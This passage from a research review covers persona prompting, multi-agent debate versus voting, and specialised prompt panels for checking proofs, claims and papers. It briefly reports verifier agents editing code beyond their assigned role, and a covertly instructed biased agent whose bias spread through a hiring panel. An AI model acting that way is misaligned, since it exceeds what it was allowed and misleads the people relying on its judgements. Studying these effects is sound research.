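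Irrelevant persona details, such as a name or a favourite colour, also affected accuracy, lowering it by almost 30 points in the worst case. Some of the largest drops may come from answers in a format that the scoring software didn't recognise.

Results from 2026 are mixed. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cognitive Enhancement* that accuracy on the same test barely changed for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but rose from 84.1% to 85.6% for the 32-billion-parameter version. They also tested the role prompt in other languages. Llama3-8B scored 61.1% with no role, 61.8% with an English role and 33.3% with the same role in Khmer, so the wording of a persona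 can affect accuracy far more than the expertise it describes.

These differences are small, but large enough to decide whether a persona vote works. In the earlier example of three voters, the break-even loss was about two and a half points per agent. The 3.6-point loss that Hu, Rostami and Thomason measured would exceed that, while Zhuang and colleagues' larger models would have no loss.

### Facts and style

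Personas have a clearer effect on how a model writes. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions. A second model graded the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them. The last column of the table shows the results when a search picked the most suitable of 38 detailed expert roles for each question.

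| Score out of 5 | No role | General expert | Selected expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Average of six scores | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The experts wrote deeper but less clear answers, and accuracy hardly changed. The selected expert did slightly better than no role on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, and worse on requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation.

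Hu, Rostami and Thomason found a similar split on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that a model grades out of 10. Expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. On one test, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. The researchers argue that personas strengthen what a model learned in training to follow instructions, such as tone, format and refusal, but interfere with its use of facts it learned earlier. In one example, a model correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematician persona.

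However, personas do not always help with format. For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took role-play requests from real chat logs, made a version of each without the role, and added rules that software could check, such as a word count or a ban on commas. All eight models followed the rules less well with a persona. Scores fell by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 30 for Llama-3.3-70B. Expert depth improved by 8 points for GPT-5.4 and by 18 to 20 for four Qwen3.5 models, but not for Claude. Ji and colleagues also warn that personas lead models to state more unsupported specifics, but their evidence for this is weaker, because no model's score on that measure changed by more than 2.5 points.

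When agents vote on letters or numbers, the vote discards any depth and tone their personas add but still reflects any loss of accuracy. If a persona makes an agent ignore the required answer format, its vote may not count at all. A merged essay can keep the extra depth, which may be why Do and colleagues' experts did better on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice tests.

### Choosing the most different personas

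A single persona may do little harm, but a team also needs its personas to differ in ways that matter. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested this on 23 open models, most with fewer than 36 billion parameters. The researchers chose small models partly because they still make enough mistakes for a better method to show an improvement.

The tests were 100 arithmetic expressions, 100 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and biographies of 40 computer scientists. Three agents debated for three rounds under Du and colleagues' protocol and then voted. The control was a vote over nine separate answers from the same model, so both methods generated nine answers per question.

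Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 "extreme" personas for the teams, including a Roman imperial jurist, a stand-up comedian, a pre-lingual infant and a Zen master who speaks only in koans (paradoxical riddles). For each model, they searched every combination for the team whose members differed most.

To measure how much the personas differed, they fed the model each persona's "You are ..." sentence and averaged the model's internal activations into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. They scaled every arrow to length one. Three arrows from a common corner form the edges of a slanted box, which has a volume of one if the arrows are at right angles and almost no volume if they point in nearly the same direction. The most varied trio is the one whose box has the largest volume.

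The calculation starts with a table S of the similarities between arrows, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The determinant of S equals the square of the box's volume. For three personas that all have similarity s to one another,

det S = (1 − s)²(1 + 2s)

This gives 1 when s = 0, 0.5 when s = 0.5 and 0.028 when s = 0.9. The score falls steeply as personas become more alike, and a single near-duplicate pair is enough to bring it close to zero. Fifty personas form 19,600 possible trios, few enough to check them all.

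### Persona teams against plain samples

The table gives averages over the 23 models. The biography scores are the percentage of checkable claims that the reference article supports.

| Task | One agent | Persona debate | Plain debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.0% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 75.2% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
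| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 73.9% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 51.8% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

Persona teams scored higher than one agent on the three question sets, but the lead was statistically significant only on MMLU. They scored lower than one agent on arithmetic and biographies, and lower than nine plain samples on every task. Plain debate roughly tied with the vote on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. Debate also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens.

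The scores for one agent are probably too low to be a fair baseline. The lone agent was asked to double-check its own answer instead of seeing other agents' answers, and a similar request lowered MMLU scores in Du and colleagues' original experiment. The scoring software must also have failed to read some of the lone agent's answers, since Llama-3.2-3B scored 17% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. On CommonsenseQA, that model scored 26% alone and 53% with personas. Excluding it shrinks the persona teams' average lead over one agent on that test from 1.3 points to 0.1.

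The biography scores are also hard to compare. Nine biographies can't be combined by majority vote, so Ferreira and colleagues pooled the claims from all nine and calculated the share that was correct. This score describes a set of drafts rather than a finished biography. The personas did significantly worse on this task when a Google model was the judge, but no worse when either of two OpenAI models was.

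On MMLU, the personas' overall deficit came from the weaker models. The ten models that scored above 80% alone averaged 87.3% with persona teams and 86.0% with the vote of nine. Among the weaker models, Mistral-7B scored 45% with personas and 59% with the vote. On CommonsenseQA, though, the ten stronger models did worst with personas, averaging 84.3%, compared with 86.6% with the vote and 86.2% alone.

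Ferreira and colleagues report that personas tend to hurt performance less as models improve, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They suggest that playing a part uses up capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. Personas still lowered the CommonsenseQA scores of even the better models in the pool.

### Eleven steps from near-copies to strangers

Persona teams could lose to plain debate because the personas are too different to work together, or because any persona hurts performance. To find out which, Ferreira and colleagues ranked all the persona trios for each model by volume and tested eleven, from the most alike to the most varied. The table compares the most alike and most varied trios with plain debate.

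| Change from plain debate, in points | Most alike | Most varied |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| MMLU | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 | −4.4 |
| Biographies | −7.1 | −3.8 |

Ferreira and colleagues call the loss a "persona tax, not a diversity tax". Near-identical personas did the most harm and more varied ones recovered part of the loss, which is good evidence that variety did not cause it.

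The ladder does not isolate the effect of similarity, because each step also uses different personas. The most similar trios tended to contain personas that judge everything by a single measure, and these may be bad at answering questions. Individual personas differed by 21 points in how much they lowered accuracy, and the length of the description explained less than a tenth of this variation. One persona, the contrarian sceptic, is meant only to argue against the majority, which is a poor instruction when the majority is right. Testing three copies of each persona would have separated the effect of bad personas from the effect of similarity.

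The persona agents all ran at a temperature of 1, while the plain debaters ran at temperatures spread between 0.5 and 1. This difference probably explains little of the loss, because Ferreira and colleagues found that using the same spread in the plain vote changed accuracy by less than half a point. However, temperature may matter more in the debate, since three debaters smooth out random mistakes less well than a vote of nine. Ferreira and colleagues did not run the plain debate at a temperature of 1.

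They attribute the recovery to varied personas making different mistakes, which a vote can correct. But more varied teams did not disagree more in the first round, before the agents had read one another's answers. If two agents are each right with probability p and their errors have correlation r, exactly one is right on a share 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) of questions. With p = 75%, lowering r from 0.7 to 0.5 would raise that share from 11% to 19%. The first-round results therefore give no sign that the errors became less alike. This is only a rough check, because agents can also disagree by giving two different wrong answers. The recovery may instead have come from better personas in the varied trios.

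### Teams that mix models

Ferreira and colleagues also tested teams of three agents that each used a different model and no persona. Across 80 such teams, debate averaged 88.4% and a vote of nine samples from the same three models averaged 89.4%. Voting led by 1.04 points before rounding, with a 95% margin of about half a point, and by 0.93 points on a second set of questions.

Debate came out ahead in a few of the dozens of comparisons, which could be due to chance. It led by 0.4 points when all three models were strong, and by 2.8 points on MMLU in five-agent teams with two copies of their weakest model. The strength of the models in a team mattered much more than how the team reached a decision. Debating teams of strong models averaged 93.7%, while debating teams of weak models averaged 75.6%.

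Most of the benefit of discussion came from reading the other answers once. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% for a vote on the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed about level for three more rounds. The first vote used only three answers, so this gain reflects both discussion and extra computation.

Some mixed teams scored at least ten points higher than their best member did alone, usually by a wider margin with voting than with debate. Ferreira and colleagues therefore advise people who use small models to pool several different ones. But this comparison is between nine answers from the team and one agent running the best model. The best model might have gained much of the same benefit if it had also been sampled nine times.

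### Two errors with opposite effects

The first version of the main results made debate look worse than it was. Each round of debate adds text that the agents must read, and a model can only handle a limited amount, called its *context window*. Five of the models wrote such long chains of reasoning that the debates filled the window and the agents returned empty answers, which the software marked as wrong. With seven agents, Qwen3.5-27B left at least 93% of its final answers empty on several tasks.

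When Ferreira and colleagues reran these debates with a larger window, the average gap between debate and the vote fell from 1.84 points to 0.06. Anyone comparing debate with voting on long-reasoning models needs to check for overflow, because it looks just like a failure of discussion.

On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, a software error initially favoured debate. The software set each model's token limit by its name, but it failed to recognise eight reasoning models and gave them about 4,000 tokens instead of 41,000. Models answering alone ran out of tokens, while debaters could finish sooner by starting from one another's conclusions. Correcting the error turned debate's 3.2-point lead over voting into a 0.6-point deficit, which is too small to count.

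Similar problems may remain in the main table. All three Qwen3.5 models scored two or three points lower on GSM8K with a vote of nine than with one agent, and 8, 8 and 11 points lower on MMLU-Pro. A vote should rarely do so much worse than a single answer, so some of the nine answers may still have been cut short. If so, the table understates the vote's scores, and the vote's lead over persona teams should be larger.

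Even if every score is correct, the choice of questions and personas limits what the results show. Every model answered the same 100 questions per task, so averaging over 23 models reduces the noise in each model's answers but not the effect of an unusual set of questions. The personas are a more serious limit. Ferreira and colleagues tested personas such as a Zen master, which may be a handicap in arithmetic, but they did not test mathematicians on mathematics or doctors on medicine. Their results are strong evidence against choosing personas for strangeness, but much weaker evidence against choosing suitable experts.

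### Why different personas give similar answers

First-round disagreement may have stayed the same because a persona changes how a model sounds more than what it concludes. *Social Chain of Thought* and *More Debate, Same Evidence* measured this directly. In *Social Chain of Thought* (2026), errors correlated at 0.690 between Qwen-2.5-32B agents with the same persona and at 0.648 between agents with different ones. For a Gemma-4 model, the figures were 0.667 and 0.644. The margins of error overlap for both models. Even if the Qwen difference is real, five agents with different personas provide only 1.39 effective votes, compared with 1.33 for five with the same persona.

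A persona with a contrary role can make a larger difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic assessed claims from six datasets. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's was between 0.67 and 0.93 on every dataset. Between the advocate's errors and the sceptic's, it was 0.98 on one dataset but 0.29 on another. An agent that objected to everything would also make different mistakes from the advocate, so a low correlation does not show that the sceptic is useful.

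Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, studied much larger groups. They gave eight models 1,144 invented profiles, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had every character fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire. They then compared the responses with those of 2,058 Americans. The Americans' responses spread out fairly evenly, while most models' responses formed separate clusters. The researchers call this *persona collapse*. Increasing the number of characters from 50 to 1,100 filled few of the gaps.

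Some of the clustering probably comes from the profiles, because each sets five personality traits to low, neutral or high. A model that follows these settings literally will produce clusters that vary in about five independent ways. That is close to the researchers' estimates of 4.6 to 7.3 for seven of the models, compared with 14.4 for people.

The moral judgements are harder to explain in this way. On 17 of 131 ethical scenarios, all 1,144 characters played by Qwen3-4B gave the same rating. Collapse depended on the task as well as the model. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, gave the middle answer to 84% of the personality items but used the widest range of ratings on the moral scenarios. None of the eight models was a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and larger models may differentiate the characters more.

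In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), a model rated how city scenes would feel to people. Pooled ratings from about 1,194 different personas per image agreed with human ratings no better than pooled ratings from five runs without personas, and sometimes less well. Similar judgements across the personas would explain this result.

Personas can still be told apart by what they write. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier read posts and comments by agents with 43 different personas and identified the right one 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. This doesn't contradict the evidence of collapse, because a vote counts only the option each agent chooses. A Roman jurist and a pirate captain can write in recognisably different ways and still choose the same wrong option.

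Discussion can reduce the remaining differences. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents that shared a model and differed only in persona and objective. In one task, four reviewers scored a program for security, efficiency, correctness and readability, and another agent revised it between rounds. The reviewers' scores converged. Some of that agreement may reflect better code, since the revisions reduced the overall rate of security flaws, but certain kinds of flaw became more common.

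That explanation doesn't apply to their hiring experiment, because the candidate's résumé stayed the same throughout. Four agents assessed the candidate from different angles, and one had secret instructions to favour stereotypical choices. Its bias spread to the other three and persisted after the researchers removed the biased agent from the team.

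## Specialised prompts for checking proofs, claims and texts

Asking a model to check whether a proof covers every case gives it a definite job, whereas asking it to play a Roman jurist gives it no particular way to answer an arithmetic question. Different checking jobs might turn up different mistakes. A single agent can also achieve more by checking than by solving. If only one agent in nine solves a problem, the other eight may outvote it, and nothing about the right number distinguishes it from the wrong ones. A checker that finds a false step can quote it for anyone to examine, so one checker in nine can be enough, provided that the rule for merging the verdicts lets its objection count.

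### ChatEval's referees

Early work used panels of checkers to judge the quality of texts. In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had agents discuss which of two chatbots had better answered an open-ended question. The agents took roles such as critic, psychologist, scientist or member of the general public. In the main set-up, two agents spoke in turn for two rounds. The score was how often the panel's verdict matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on 80 questions.

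| Judges, all running on ChatGPT | Matches with people | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.8% | 43 |
| Two agents with the same role | 53.8% | 43 |
| Two agents with different roles | 60.0% | 48 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that different roles are essential, and later papers often cite the result that way. The conclusion rests on a gain of five questions with ChatGPT. With GPT-4, the panel gained two, going from 49 to 51. FairEval, an earlier method that uses no roles, matched people on 47 questions with ChatGPT, one fewer than the panel. It draws several pieces of evidence from one judge and balances the order in which the judge sees the two answers.

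The control with identical roles was also weak, because the agents ran at a temperature of zero and so had little to discuss.

The roles are also an odd fit for the task. Chan and colleagues modelled them on roles from a study of news summaries, and the "News Author" had to focus on consistency with the original article, although an open-ended question doesn't have one. The expertise in the prompts was mostly irrelevant, so if the gain is real, it may have come from giving the two agents different starting points. Adding roles helped only up to three or four (62.5%), and adding rounds of discussion did not help.

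Later results for panels of judges are mixed. *CLIN* (2026) had Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude score the creativity of short literary texts in Persian. Debate and majority voting agreed with human ratings about equally well. Voting did about as well as the best single model but cost more. *MADRAG* (2026) describes an essay-scoring system, MAGIC, that gives each agent one criterion, such as grammar or organisation, and reports substantial gains over a single agent. Splitting up the criteria is closer to dividing work than to role-play, and the proof checkers below use the same idea.

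### How many objections should reject a proof

Under a *veto* rule, a single objection rejects the proof. The panel can therefore catch a flaw that only one checker sees, but one mistaken objection is also enough to reject a sound proof. If 12 independent checkers each wrongly reject 10% of sound proofs, the panel accepts only 0.9¹², or 28%, of sound proofs and rejects the other 72%.

The table uses a second invented figure, that each checker catches 40% of flawed proofs, and shows the results as the rule requires more objections. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a checker that rejects everything scores 50%.

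| Objections needed to reject | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed proofs caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (veto) | 71.8% | 99.8% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 34.1% | 98.0% | 82.0% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 91.7% | 90.3% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 56.2% | 77.9% |
| 7 (majority) | under 0.1% | 15.8% | 57.9% |

A single checker has a balanced accuracy of 65%, which is better than either the veto or the majority vote. As Condorcet's theorem predicts, the majority vote fails because each checker misses most flaws. Rejecting a proof when at least three checkers object works far better than either rule, because on average about five checkers object to a flawed proof and about one objects to a sound one.

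The best threshold depends on the checkers' error rates and on how independent their errors are. If all 12 objected to exactly the same proofs, every rule in the table would give the same result as one checker. Copies of one model fall somewhere between full independence and full overlap, so the threshold has to be chosen by testing them on real proofs.

### How small models miss errors in proofs

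*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured this on olympiad-level proofs written by language models and graded by human experts. Two of the three datasets use grades from 0 to 7, and only a proof with full marks counts as correct. The checkers were two frontier models of early 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller downloadable ones: the two gpt-oss models and the 35- and 122-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5.

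With ordinary grading prompts, average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the smaller Qwen to 87.7% for Gemini, a small gap given how much these models differ in size. Naik and colleagues also had each model grade each proof three times and measured how often all three verdicts agreed. The smaller models trailed by up to 25 points on this "self-consistency rate" (unrelated to the voting method of that name).

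Nearly all of the gap in accuracy came from accepting flawed proofs, which the small models did 13.3 points more often than the frontier models. They rejected sound proofs only 1.1 points more often. One of the three grading prompts demanded a severe step-by-step check. It brought wrong acceptances close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject sound proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points with that prompt.

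Naik and colleagues read the verdicts on flawed proofs and found two recurring failures. Sometimes the checker repeats the flaw. When one proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, gpt-oss-120b went through the same steps and approved them. Other times the checker silently repairs the proof. When a case analysis was incomplete, the model supplied the missing argument itself and then accepted the proof, which is a natural mistake for a model whose training rewards solving problems. *TeamBench* (2026) found something similar in software, where agents assigned to verify other agents' work accepted many submissions that failed. These verifiers tried to edit the code 3.6 times as often when only the prompt told them to stay in their role as when the system enforced the roles.

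### A search for prompts that find errors

Naik and colleagues then tested whether the right prompts could get a small model to spot the errors. They took 200 proofs, 140 of them flawed, from one of the datasets, IMO-GradingBench. GPT-5 Mini, given the reference solution and marking scheme, described the error in each flawed proof, and the researchers checked 15 of those descriptions by hand. They told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write and revise prompts for gpt-oss-120b until, for each flawed proof, at least one prompt led the model to find the error. A rejection counted only if the objection matched GPT-5 Mini's description, so a prompt could not score well by rejecting everything.

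The search produced 12 prompts. Three of them show how it dealt with the two failures:

- *Logic Chain Verifier* has the model identify each claim and the premises it depends on, then check whether the one follows from the other. It caught the bad inequality step that the ordinary prompt had approved.
- *Proof Repair* tells the model to try to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needs any concrete change. A model inclined to fill gaps does so openly, and the filling becomes the evidence against the proof.
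- *Extreme Skeptic* starts from the assumption that the proof is wrong and rejects it if there is any doubt about any step.

Together, the 12 prompts led gpt-oss-120b to the right error in 137 of the 140 flawed proofs. Extreme Skeptic, the best-known strict prompt, found only 108 on its own. Some pairs of prompts gave very different verdicts. For example, a general strict grader and a prompt that looks for counterexamples to stated lemmas disagreed on 51% of the proofs.

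This is an oracle score, however, and twelve tries with a single prompt would also find more errors than one try. The strictest prompts also reject many sound proofs. The worst of the 12 rejected 37.3% of them, so a system that rejects a proof whenever any one prompt does would reject at least that many.

The prompts also read like notes on the proofs they came from, although Naik and colleagues had asked for general instructions. The lemma-checking prompt warns about removing an edge from a star-shaped graph, and another lists specific false steps about primes and divisibility. When other models used the same 12 prompts, gpt-oss-20b rejected 137 of the 140 flawed proofs and the smaller Qwen rejected only 90. About 85% of those objections matched the real error, so the two models correctly found roughly 117 and 76 errors. The strong result for gpt-oss-120b is therefore partly due to tuning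 the prompts on that model and those proofs.

### Twelve calls and a threshold of eight

A usable checker also has to accept sound proofs. Naik and colleagues ran a second search from the same prompts, but aimed for balanced accuracy and let the search choose the voting threshold as well. The winning panel makes 12 calls. Five use the same general grading prompt, which asks for a score from 0 to 7, and any score below 7 counts as a rejection. The other seven each use a different specialised prompt. These prompts tell the model, for example, to find the first wrong step, compare what the proof shows with what the problem asked, sort claims by how suspicious they are, or check the conditions of every theorem. The panel accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it.

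This panel uses none of the three prompts described above in its original form. The new sceptic looks for "only real flaws, not nitpicks", and lets small gaps pass if a reader could easily fill them. Another prompt tells the model to be lenient with computational details in geometry and strict about missing cases in number theory. Much of the second search seems to have gone into making the specialists less severe.

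A proof needs eight acceptances out of 12 to pass, so five objections reject it. A lone specialist that sees the flaw can't reject the proof, and even four specialists can't if everyone else accepts it. The five general calls can reject a proof together even if all seven specialists accept it. The panel therefore works more like a repeated general judgement that specialists can tip than a set of checks that each carry a veto.

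The clearest gain was for the smaller Qwen on ProofBench, which was not the source of the 200 tuning proofs. Its balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% with its best ordinary prompt to 85.2% with the panel, above both frontier models. That is a gain of 9.7 points, but Naik and colleagues give 9.1 as their largest, so one of these figures must be slightly off. Three runs of the panel agreed on 92.0% of proofs, compared with 76.8% for three runs of the single prompt. All four small models improved on all three datasets.

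On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120b with the panel accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of sound ones. Gemini at its low-effort setting also accepted 14% of flawed proofs, while GPT-5.2 accepted 5%. A user mainly concerned with keeping out false proofs therefore still had reason to prefer GPT-5.2 to the small models with the panel. Newer versions of both frontier models have since been released, and the study doesn't show how much a panel would add to those.

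### Variety against repetition

These results compare 12 calls with one, so on their own they are weak evidence about the effect of variety. Naik and colleagues ran two more informative controls, each on the smaller Qwen and on gpt-oss-120b. In one, they merged all the prompts into a single long prompt and ran it once. It did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Listing everything to check in one prompt apparently doesn't replace checking each thing separately, perhaps because a model gives each item on a long list less attention. But the merged prompt also used only one call, which could explain the result too.

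The other control repeated the best single prompt 12 times and used a voting threshold chosen after the results were known, which favoured the control. Averaged over all three datasets, the varied panel still had higher balanced accuracy and more repeatable verdicts. Because both used the same number of calls, this is some of the best published evidence that different prompts can beat identical ones.

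The panel's prompts came from a long search, but it isn't clear whether the repeated prompt did too. If the repeated prompt was one of the ordinary grading prompts, the panel had better wording as well as more variety. Running the panel's own general prompt 12 times, with its own best threshold, would separate the effect of wording from the effect of variety.

Naik and colleagues say the repeated prompt's verdicts are unstable because its 12 votes are highly correlated. That can't be quite right for a single proof, because separate runs of one prompt on it are independent draws. A better explanation is that each of the different prompts accepts or rejects a given proof more consistently. If call i accepts the proof with probability pᵢ, the variance of the number of acceptances is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For a fixed expected number of acceptances, that sum is largest when every pᵢ is the same,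 as it is when one prompt is repeated.

Suppose one prompt accepts a borderline proof two thirds of the time. Twelve runs of it give eight acceptances on average, right at the threshold, and the panel accepts the proof 63% of the time. Three runs of the whole panel all agree only 30% of the time. Now suppose the panel uses twelve different prompts, of which eight accept the proof 95% of the time and four accept it 10% of the time. The average is still eight, but the total varies less, and three runs of the panel all agree 46% of the time. The panel is then more likely to repeat its verdict, but the verdict isn't necessarily right.

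Extra computation can also go into longer reasoning within one call. On a sample of 400 proofs, the small models did better with the panel and no extra reasoning than in high-effort mode without the panel, except that gpt-oss-120b was more accurate with high effort. Adding the panel to high-effort mode still brought some improvement.

### What the panel saw before the test

After the second search, Naik and colleagues compared the leading combinations of prompts and thresholds on 400 further proofs and kept the best. They call these 400 proofs a holdout set, but using them to choose the winner made them part of the tuning, because the combination that scores best will have done so partly by luck. The results for IMO-GradingBench also cover all 1,000 proofs in the dataset, including the fifth that the search had used.

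Overfitting probably doesn't explain much of the gain. The search used verdicts only from gpt-oss-120b, yet the panel also improved the Qwen models, and did so on datasets that supplied none of the 200 proofs in the search. Overfitting to one model's quirks would not carry over like that. The exact margins are less reliable than the direction, and testing on a fresh set of proofs would settle them.

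Two other studies show that selecting prompts on small samples can mislead badly. *More Debate, Same Evidence* tested two rewrites of the prompts for the panel of sceptic, advocate and domain expert mentioned earlier. Both scored 66.7% on 24 development questions, but on 120 new questions one scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%. The original prompts had scored 53.3%. The second study, discussed below, involves personas that compare stories.

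### A sceptic whose veto comes last

Each agent on that panel read a claim and some evidence and decided whether the evidence supported the claim. The sceptic looked for contradictions and unsupported details. The advocate accepted paraphrase and direct inference as support. The domain expert checked that the evidence covered every name, number and relation in the claim. All three ran on GPT-5.5 Chat. Each gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and then gave a second verdict.

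The sceptic nominally had a veto, but the merging rule counted votes first, and if two agents agreed, their verdict stood. With three agents, two will always agree unless at least one abstains or gives some other answer, so the sceptic could block a claim only in those few cases. The advocate and the domain expert usually decided the outcome, and their errors correlated at 0.86 across the six datasets. By the formula for effective votes, the pair counted as 2/1.86, or about 1.1 independent voters.

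The paper treats this order of rules as part of a structural limit on what the panel could do. The panel's errors suggest that the veto should not have come first, even on a set of Wikipedia claims where the sceptic's errors were quite unlike the advocate's. Of the 120 questions in the prompt experiment, 49 stayed wrong under every version of the prompts, and in 40 of those the panel had rejected a claim that the evidence supported. A stronger veto would have made that kind of mistake more common.

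The panel's gains also depend on which single agent it is compared with. Compared with the smaller GPT-5 mini, its scores ranged from 8.5 points higher on the VitaminC dataset to 4.4 points lower on scientific claims. The panel ran on a stronger model, so even the 8.5-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of having three roles. A single reasoning model scored 90.9% on VitaminC, 1.3 points higher than the panel.

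The roles mostly shifted the panel's threshold for accepting a claim. On VitaminC, the panel correctly identified 18 percentage points more of the supported claims than GPT-5 mini and about as many of the unsupported ones. On a set of machine-written summaries and answers, it identified 10.7 points more of the unsupported claims but 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones. The agent that spoke first pulled the others towards its own leaning, and on the scientific claims the order of speaking alone changed accuracy by up to eight points. The best rewritten prompt corrected seven answers, all on questions where the panel had previously abstained.

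The best version of the prompt produced a correct answer to every question that any other version got right, so no vote across the versions could have beaten it. Naik and colleagues found the opposite with proofs. A long proof can contain errors in many places, and a prompt that directs the model to the lemmas makes it check places that another prompt does not. A short claim presented with its evidence leaves less to search. The model mostly has to judge how much support is enough, and three copies of one model judge that similarly.

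### Literary critics and taxi drivers

Some judgements have no agreed standard. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a story and asked which of two other stories resembled it more. They used 31 personas: 18 "practitioners" with a particular way of reading, such as a psychoanalyst, a postcolonial critic or a data scientist, and 13 lay people, including a taxi driver, a nurse and a sixteenth-century pirate.

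| On 200 questions | Practitioners | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy alone | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.388 | 0.461 |
| Accuracy of the group's vote | 76.0% | 75.3% |

The practitioners were slightly worse individually but slightly better as a group, because their mistakes overlapped less. Upravitelev and colleagues present this as an argument for diversity of interpretation, and it is the pattern we would expect from the trade-off between accuracy and correlation. But the groups' votes differ by only 0.7 points, or one or two questions out of 200, and some of that difference comes from there being more practitioners. Random groups of 13 practitioners averaged 75.8%, and 95% of such groups scored between 75.2% and 76.4%, a range that includes the lay people's score. With the Gemma model alone, the lay people's vote was better, at 74.5% against 74.1%.

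Most of the headline system's gain came from pooling in general. A single persona on a single model averaged 66%, while the vote over all 31 personas on all three models scored 75.8%. That vote also combined different models, and the main results include no vote over repeated runs of a plain prompt, so they don't show how much the personas added. Going from one persona to 31 raised Gemma's accuracy from 71.9% to 74.5%, but the high-school student persona alone also scored 74.5%.

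This study provides the other example of misleading selection. A search through every possible subset of the personas, millions of teams in all, found an eight-persona team that scored 82.0% on the 200 development questions. That was too few questions to choose among so many teams. On 400 new questions, the team scored 70.5%, compared with 70.3% for a simple vote over all the personas.

The least accurate personas may not have been wrong. The feminist critic and the gender analyst ranked at or near the bottom, and other practitioners also did worse when they wrote about gender. Their answers were right 42% of the time when they mentioned "gender roles" and 66% of the time otherwise. But the people who produced the answer key did not agree much with each other, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Judging two stories alike because both are about unhappy marriages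 is not an error in the way that approving a false lemma is. A majority vote treats both as noise to cancel out, which is reasonable for the lemma but less clearly so for the stories.

### Feedback on research papers

Checking a research paper combines these tasks. Some flaws are errors, others are matters of taste, and the author wants to know which to act on. Human reviewers mostly make different comments on the same paper. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026) cites a finding that two people's reviews share 28% to 35% of their comments, about the same as a GPT-4 review shares with a person's.

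Early results favoured panels. The same paper reports that 29% of comments from a system called MARG were generic, compared with 60% from GPT-4 alone. D'Arcy, in *Large Language Models for Automatic Peer Review and Revision in Scientific Documents*, likewise found that discussion among several copies of a model made feedback better and more specific. But MARG divided each paper under review among its agents because the full text would not fit into one model's context window. Much of its advantage may have come from reading the paper properly, which no longer requires a team if one model can take in the whole text.

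*DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) uses debate in a way that suits checking better than a vote does. Reviewer agents propose weaknesses, and author agents argue back. A single reviewer's objection can survive, but only if it withstands the reply, which in principle avoids the problem with the veto. Another module, trained on human reviews, ranks the surviving weaknesses by severity and shows the user only the most severe. Zou and colleagues report more valid and more specific criticisms than earlier methods on two benchmarks.

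The most direct test of whether authors benefit went against the panels. For *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) built two debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, and expected them to win. In a preregistered study, they asked researchers who had written 44 meta-analyses in economics (papers that combine results from many earlier studies) to rank three AI reports on their own work by usefulness. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model. The researchers didn't know which report was which, and all three had the same template and length.

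The authors preferred the single pass, giving it an average rank of 1.59, where 1 is best, compared with 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research. The 95% margins on these gaps of 0.57 and 0.66 places exclude zero. Paper-workshop had used about thirty times as many tokens.

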